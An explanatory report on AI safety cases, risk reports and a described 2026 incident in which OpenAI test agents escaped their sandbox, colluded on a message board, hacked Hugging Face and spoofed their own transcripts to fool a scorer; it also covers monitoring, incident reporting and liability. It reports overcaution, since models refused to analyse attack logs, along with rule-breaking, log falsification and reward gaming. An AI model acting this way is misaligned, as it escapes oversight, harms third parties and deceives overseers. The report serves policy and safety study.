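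The critics also found missing steps in the reasoning. In one sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. In the power company example, that would mean concluding "no blackout" from "50 networks out of 400" without giving the experts' reasons for the 20% limit.

It is also unclear what counts as a hazard. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A developer that applied the definition strictly could leave out a flaw that had so far done only minor harm.

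Their example safety case starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two dangers. The model could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards.

The weapons part of the case is roughly that a model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers. Some requests will still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. Someone in the company, identified by name or role, has to accept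 that side effect and the remaining risk.

A record like this gives a reviewer many more decisions to question than a set of test scores does, but it doesn't remove the basic difficulty with deception. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which training reduced scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer doesn't share) from over 10% to under 1%. A model that had only become better at recognising the tests could show the same fall. The worked case also draws its evidence from published studies of various systems, so it is a template for an argument and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

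They also recommend the ALARP principle for deciding how much risk to accept. They point out that the destruction of humanity would seem to be infinitely severe, so no probability of a model causing it would be low enough. ALARP doesn't solve that problem, because if the harm is infinite, every safety measure is worth its cost. A regulator would still have to give the catastrophe a finite weight or set a separate limit on its probability.

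In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to safety cases altogether. He argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence and reporting the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that he described a bad safety case, like the Nimrod's, and that making a good one involves collecting evidence about risk from the start.

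### Risk reports and their readers

Anthropic's practice is closer to what Greenblatt proposed. A risk report estimates how large a risk is and doesn't have to conclude that it is acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which the company published in October 2025. They judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models taking harmful actions of their own that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and acknowledged that its own methods at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

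Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one it had not released. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyberattacks are not among the report's main threats. A month before the cut-off date, the government had blocked two of the company's models because of their hacking ability.

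METR published two reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The review of automated research went much deeper. This part of the report covers models that speed up the development of their successors, so that dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

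Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this danger, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The public version of the August report put the speed-up below that level (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

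The confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

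METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers' separate study of the following months estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR published both documents on 5 November 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic had stated in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

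The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. An offshore operator has to show that it is on the safe side of a limit, and by that standard an estimate of 1.97 would not have been enough.

| | British offshore safety case | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standard | The law | Anthropic |
| When outsiders finish their review | Before the platform operates | Up to 16 weeks after the date the report covers |
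| What the outsiders see | The whole case, and the operator's answers to formal questions | What Anthropic agrees to share |
| What happens if they disagree | The platform may not operate | Anthropic decides |

Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and secrecy on this subject may even be good for safety. A regulator could keep the same evidence confidential and still act on it, whereas METR can only publish its conclusions.

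Outside evaluators' access has improved. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

### Is AI too different?

Engineers can calculate how quickly smoke will enter an offshore refuge when its door seals wear out, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model fails. Feakins and colleagues expect that many of the numerical methods engineers use elsewhere will be hard to apply to frontier AI. Aviation regulators judge software by how its developers made it, but they can also compare it with a detailed specification, which a general-purpose model lacks. Evidence of careful development, though useful, therefore supports a weaker conclusion for AI than for flight controls.

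Another difference is that malicious users, unlike physical hazards such as corrosion, can study a safeguard and change their methods. A month without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has found a weakness yet. The developer can respond by paying people to keep attacking its safeguards, and by agreeing in advance that the safety case lapses when one of them succeeds.

Safety cases also go out of date quickly. METR published its last review of the August report 16 weeks after the report's cut-off date. By then, METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. A case valid for just under four months, as in the power company example, would expire at about the time such a review ended. An expiry date is still useful because it stops a company from relying on an old conclusion, but reviewers would have to start before the model is finished and re-examine only what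 has changed.

Even a weak safety case can be useful if it makes its assumptions clear. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

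The outsiders could find these faults because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. A reader with less expertise might have seen only the words "very low" and felt reassured, as people did with the Nimrod. So a weak case helps when someone competent criticizes it and the developer has to respond, but it can do harm when neither happens.

A developer can also make a safety case easier to defend by claiming less. Britain's nuclear regulator could consider AI for reading weld images because the task was narrow and the system stayed fixed after training. Similarly, a developer might argue only that it is safe to let 50 named power companies use a model for three months to find flaws in their own networks. These limits would exclude most malicious users and leave less time for the evidence to go out of date, but they would do less to show that the model itself can be trusted. Mythos 5 exceeded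 its instructions when its only user was a government institute testing it for safety.

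## What must happen when an AI system acts outside its operator's control?

A developer's claims about a model can prove wrong while the model is still being tested. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The immediate harm was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

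### From the first signs to the response

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them very hard problems, some of which may have had no solution, and left out many of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work offline and, in most cases, separately. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios.

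| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | Staff on call decide the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents knocks out an internal service | The security team removes exposed passwords and rebuilds the service, and testing resumes |
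| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | None from OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of passwords | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and investigates |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | It tells Hugging Face and the public |

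Almost eight weeks passed between the first signs and the decision to stop. In early July, the security team treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and fixed it competently. They didn't know that agents had been using the service to pass messages, so they had no reason to ask what the agents would do once it was working. The warning from the Davis-Besse reactor before the Three Mile Island accident was lost in a similar way, because the people who understood it didn't make the decisions.

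Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It reported the attack to law enforcement before it learned whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI called Hugging Face about ten days after the attack, according to James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own alert had come two days before the call.

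An internal research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). These steps dealt with only that model. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, so later models could learn to do the same, which was a good reason to delay training too. The company paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

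In June, the test kept running because nobody was convinced it had to stop. OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, but they may be worth it. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and prevents a break-out that would cost $20 million. Pausing then pays if the chance that the alert is real is above

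$50,000 / $20,000,000 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done. In November, the company reported that it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, and that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

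### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises companies that train or test such agents. It uses the government's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), which doesn't mean that the systems outthink people at everything. The advice is mainly for companies whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision.

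The document defines a **control incident** as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the limits its operator set or the means of human oversight. The definition applies whether the agent is in training, under test or in use, and whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because someone instructed the agent.

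A **near miss** is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a password it shouldn't have and try to log in to another company's system, but fail because the password expired the day before. This could be a near miss or a small control incident, depending on how significant the attempt is. The events OpenAI's team saw in late May seem to have been more than a near miss, since agents had already reached the internet against the rules.

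A control incident can happen without a cybersecurity incident. An agent may make an unauthorised payment without breaking into any system, so a security team that looks only for intruders could miss it.

The ten practices fall into five stages. The right-hand column applies them to July.

| Stage | Practices | The July incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisation ready to respond | The test environment failed to isolate the agents, and OpenAI later wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test |
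| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests, and agents obtained passwords belonging to a security monitoring tool |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | The test continued after the June alert |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Testing resumed after the July repair, and agents soon got out again |
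| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public two days after its alert |

Under the first practice, a company gives each agent only the access its task needs, uses machines it can discard afterwards, and restricts network connections to an approved list. It also decides in advance how to respond to particular events, and builds a way to stop agents quickly. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The second practice includes drills, a scale for the severity of incidents, and a way for outsiders to report incidents.

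CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) adds that the agencies want senior executives to hear the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. This would help with July's main organisational failure only if the executives learn what a junior team notices.

The agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. Suppose a company runs a million tests a month and agents break the rules in 1 of every 10,000. That makes 100 incidents, and staff who can read 1% of the records will see about one of them. AI monitors can read everything, but they may share blind spots with the models they watch, which would be a common-cause failure. A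 simple network block gives more independent protection because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

The ten practices are voluntary, but they describe what a careful developer would do, and a future law or court could refer to them. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### Which incidents must a developer report?

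As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California |
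| Deadline | "Without undue delay". Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
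| Testing and internal use | Disputed for models not yet on the market | Covered, if the incident meets the trigger | Much the same as in California |
| July incident | OpenAI notified the EU | Officials said it fell below the threshold | The law starts in January 2027 |

The EU's wording comes from summaries by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* and DLA Piper (2025). The definition of a serious incident leaves several terms vague. Did the agents do "serious harm to property" when they copied code and passwords? The code of practice makes July's case easier, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. (High-risk AI systems come under another article of the Act, with a general limit of 15 days, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, an online guide for developers.)

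GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports how both California and OpenAI responded. California's threshold explains much of the result. Nobody was hurt, so the closest trigger was the one on deception. It applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore lose control of its agents for weeks, and have them break into another business, without owing the state a report. New York's law probably wouldn't have required a report either, had it been in force.

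Europe's rules have a different weakness, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the reporting rules may therefore not cover the model that did most of the hacking, which was never meant for release. OpenAI does sell another model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this strengthens the case for reporting this incident. If an internal model had carried out the same break-in alone, it would be hard to decide whether it had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be covered.

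This gap matters because models may behave more dangerously in testing than after release. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If other developers also test models with fewer safeguards than they sell them with, some of the most dangerous behaviour will happen before release.

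Later events have tested the European duty. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In October, the Commission disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-outs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies.

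American states have started to consider AI development before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that an Illinois law explicitly covers development, but that the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California still depend on deployment.

### Why shorter deadlines would not have helped

OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Counted from that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before all three. The long delay came before 20 July, and these deadlines don't cover it because they start only when the developer knows about the incident.

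Emergency duties would begin sooner if they were triggered by the loss of a safeguard rather than by harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a security case before releasing a model, and treat any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident. Developers would have to tell the government within 24 hours, and officials could coordinate an emergency response. If lawmakers had extended this regime to testing, and OpenAI's security case had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, the observation in late May would have refuted that claim and counted as an incident more than six weeks before the break-in.

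GovAI similarly recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This could produce a large number of reports. Many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop. A regulator that received a full report on each one would struggle to find the important cases, so it would need a severity scale and a short form for minor ones.

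Broader reporting duties could also discourage monitoring, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, much as American pilots get some protection when they report mistakes to NASA. It also wants rules on which records developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face could not have used a reporting channel at OpenAI on 16 July, because it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

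In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's model got into three outside organisations. Victims need to know even sooner than regulators do, because they may have to change stolen passwords.

But the reporting duties in the table require reports to governments, not to victims. Data breach laws can require notice to people whose personal data has leaked, but an agent can break into a system without exposing personal data. In that case, notifying victims depends on the eighth voluntary practice, coordination with affected parties.

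### Stopping a model after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close a user's account, filter certain requests, restore an older version or, as Anthropic did in June, switch the model off for everyone. Closing one account harms few other people but does not help if the fault affects every user. Switching off the model works at once but cuts off customers who depend on it.

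Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. In July, OpenAI's agents used one outside account to relay their traffic and another to store data, so the company had to find and warn the owners of those services. Inside OpenAI, a different model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. The clean-up therefore has to cover copied passwords, leftover programs and messages to other agents, as well as the model itself.

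A developer can no longer control a model after publishing its weights. Anyone can download the weights, run them on private computers and share them. A car maker can trace most of the cars it recalls, but a developer usually has no list of everyone with a copy. If 50,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, 50 people still have copies, and each can make thousands more. Users can also remove filters that run separately from the model, and they can train the model to refuse fewer dangerous requests.

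After a model is published, its developer can ask hosting sites to take it down, which slows its spread. The developer can also warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, so they can fix the flaws before attackers use them. This works well for a known software flaw but much less well for advice on making a weapon.

Open models also help defenders. James reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, Anthropic's models refused, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run without anyone's permission. A ban on publishing weights would have removed that option. A more limited approach would be to offer a model through the developer's own service first, and publish the weights only if months of use reveal no serious danger. Reviewers should also test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

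### Who pays for the damage?

Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies worked together on the response. Another victim might sue, and under ordinary negligence law it would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The warnings in May and June would help its case. But they might not be public if OpenAI hadn't published its report, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to publish less. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

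Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its system causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. This gives developers a reason to reduce dangers that no regulator has noticed. But the victim must still trace the harm to the developer, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

The European Union has adopted part of this idea. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury or damaged personal property without proving negligence, but a business can't claim for its own losses, so the directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective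 ones.

Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims get paid, and insurers might demand better safety in return for lower premiums. AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, made this argument in 2025 and proposed linking cover to standards and audits. But many customers use the same few models, so one flaw could lead to many claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, expects to pay about $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

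Few insurers want to cover that kind of risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Developers could instead share large losses through a common pool, as American nuclear reactor owners do. But a pool needs a rule for setting each member's contribution, and nobody has the accident record needed to create one.

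## Who investigates AI incidents, and with what powers?

The law specifies who investigates an airliner crash, but OpenAI itself decided who would investigate when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It published its own account and brought in three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the research institute LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. State attorneys general can demand documents, as Alabama's did, but their job is to enforce the law.

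### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 29 July 2026, they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

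OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. Staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that did something else were likely to be missing. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, found by searching for the name of the message board the agents had used. In total, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

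About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had problems on the hacking test that nobody could solve in the intended way, and had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had described the motive as stealing the test's answers, but locking up the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer. Removing the impossible problems, by one estimate 30–40% of the test, might have.

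The researchers could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the 1,300 transcripts would hold almost two billion words and take one person about 65 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of its analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious. The researchers never caught the model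 lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### The terms of the inquiry

The agreement set seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, as well as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

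OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded both the message boards that agents had improvised since May and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

| | NTSB inquiry into an air accident | Inquiry at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Legal powers to enter the site, test wreckage and subpoena records | By agreement. The researchers could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems |
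| Independence | Public funding. Manufacturers help to establish facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis | No payment, but about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI |
| Evidence | The operator must preserve wreckage and recorders | OpenAI collected the records and shared them |
| Scope | Any cause, including decisions by managers and regulators | Seven questions, mostly about the agents |
| Publication | The NTSB decides, within limits set by law | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

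The biggest difference is scope. After the Washington collision, the NTSB listed decisions by the FAA first among the causes. The outside researchers had no mandate to examine the equivalent decision at OpenAI, where staff let the test continue after the June alert. Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI. The researchers did not see the company's report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit.

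### Was it independent?

Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had reportedly dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week (Blumenthal, 2026). His letter also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. If the agents did write them, their coordination went well beyond the board that Wijk and colleagues studied.

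Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He asked the company to answer 16 questions and provide records by 1 October (The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

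Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from researchers at METR, which depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this trade-off, because a company such as Boeing can't refuse a future investigation.

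The researchers also defend the arrangement, calling it "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had no obligation to give them access. It gave them more than 1,000 transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and raised their usage limit for its model tenfold so that they could finish. They also had the right to disclose whether redactions had removed anything important, and stated that none had, except in the places they marked.

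The findings about how the agents behaved deserve considerable trust because the researchers tested how complete their data were, described their errors, and published conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI. The inquiry provides almost no evidence about how OpenAI itself behaved, so it would be a mistake to cite it as clearing the company.

Public discussion has also gone beyond the findings. Arnold and Llerena are quoted as writing that the agents' goal was to hide their cheating, and Common Dreams adds that the agents hid it from the company's human workers. In every case where Wijk and colleagues saw agents explain why they wanted to alter transcripts, the agents' aim was to fool the automated scorer.

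### Evidence that an agent can alter

Pilots can't rewrite a flight recorder after a mistake, but the agents in July looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and partly succeeded. Some broke out of the sealed environment they ran in and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. The transcript would then show one command while a different one ran. In a test of the method, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

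An AI classifier found clear evidence of such spoofing in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because the classifier missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. Every example the researchers found was a small, obvious test. They argue that if agents had managed large-scale deception, they would probably have found some intermediate attempts too. This argument is reasonable, but successful tampering would be designed to be hard to see.

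Other records were incomplete for more ordinary reasons. When an agent's environment reset, recent activity disappeared from its transcript. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already obtained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out.

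The obvious remedy is to write logs to a separate system that agents can't reach. Investigators can also compare records held by different organisations. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the same. An agent would have had to falsify both sets of records to hide the attack completely.

To reconstruct an AI agent's decision, investigators need its logs, the instructions it received, a description of the tools it could use and what each was allowed to do, and a copy of the exact model version that they can run. In July the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, was unavailable because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators should be able to run it under secure conditions, much as crash investigators run a recovered engine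 part on a test bench.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Without readable reasoning, the researchers could have established that agents attacked Hugging Face but would have struggled to find out why.

Finding the right records can be hard even for the company that owns them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, which found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. The search relied on AI agents and missed a group of transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple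 first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. Preparing records for an outsider led Anthropic to the fourth case, so METR's inquiry into the incidents, which the two organisations agreed in September, could be useful before it reaches any conclusion.

### Causes that lie in training

An incident involving an AI agent can be caused by the agent's circumstances, its reasoning at the time, and how its developer built it. The impossible problems and the shared software store that the agents turned into a message board were circumstances. The mistaken belief about the scorer was an error of reasoning. Neither the circumstances nor the error explains why so many agents were willing to break into another company once they had the idea. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least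 four hours when the attack began took part in the attack.

That willingness probably came from training. OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and one of its researchers told the outsiders that training had also taught agents to cooperate in some situations. Wijk and colleagues could not test either explanation.

METR had described what such a test would need the day before the inquiry began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would interview staff, and search the training data to see how often a model had been rewarded for similar behaviour. They could also run ablation tests, in which developers repeat part of the training without certain data and check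 whether the behaviour disappears. For example, if agents trained without the cooperation exercises still joined the attack, investigators could rule those exercises out as a necessary cause. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested a quicker first report on the basic facts.

Investigators with good access may still disagree, as Anthropic and AISI did about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They published separate analyses in October, which is better than publishing one because readers can see which conclusion is in doubt.

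The details of training are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI redacted some of what the researchers wrote about how its internal model was trained and used. It let them quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, though their private version had more than 100. The redactions in METR's November study of Anthropic's research went further, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where evidence was withheld, but they can't assess that evidence themselves.

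A public investigator would also have to balance openness and secrecy. The NTSB publishes cockpit transcripts but not the audio. Similarly, an AI investigator could read everything but publish only the general cause, such as "training rewarded agents for bypassing access controls", and withhold the details needed to reproduce it. Other developers could then check their own training for the same fault.

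### Voluntary reports

By autumn 2026, organisations were disclosing more incidents without waiting for an investigator. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. AISI published an account of the incident in its own Mythos 5 tests, for which it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July.

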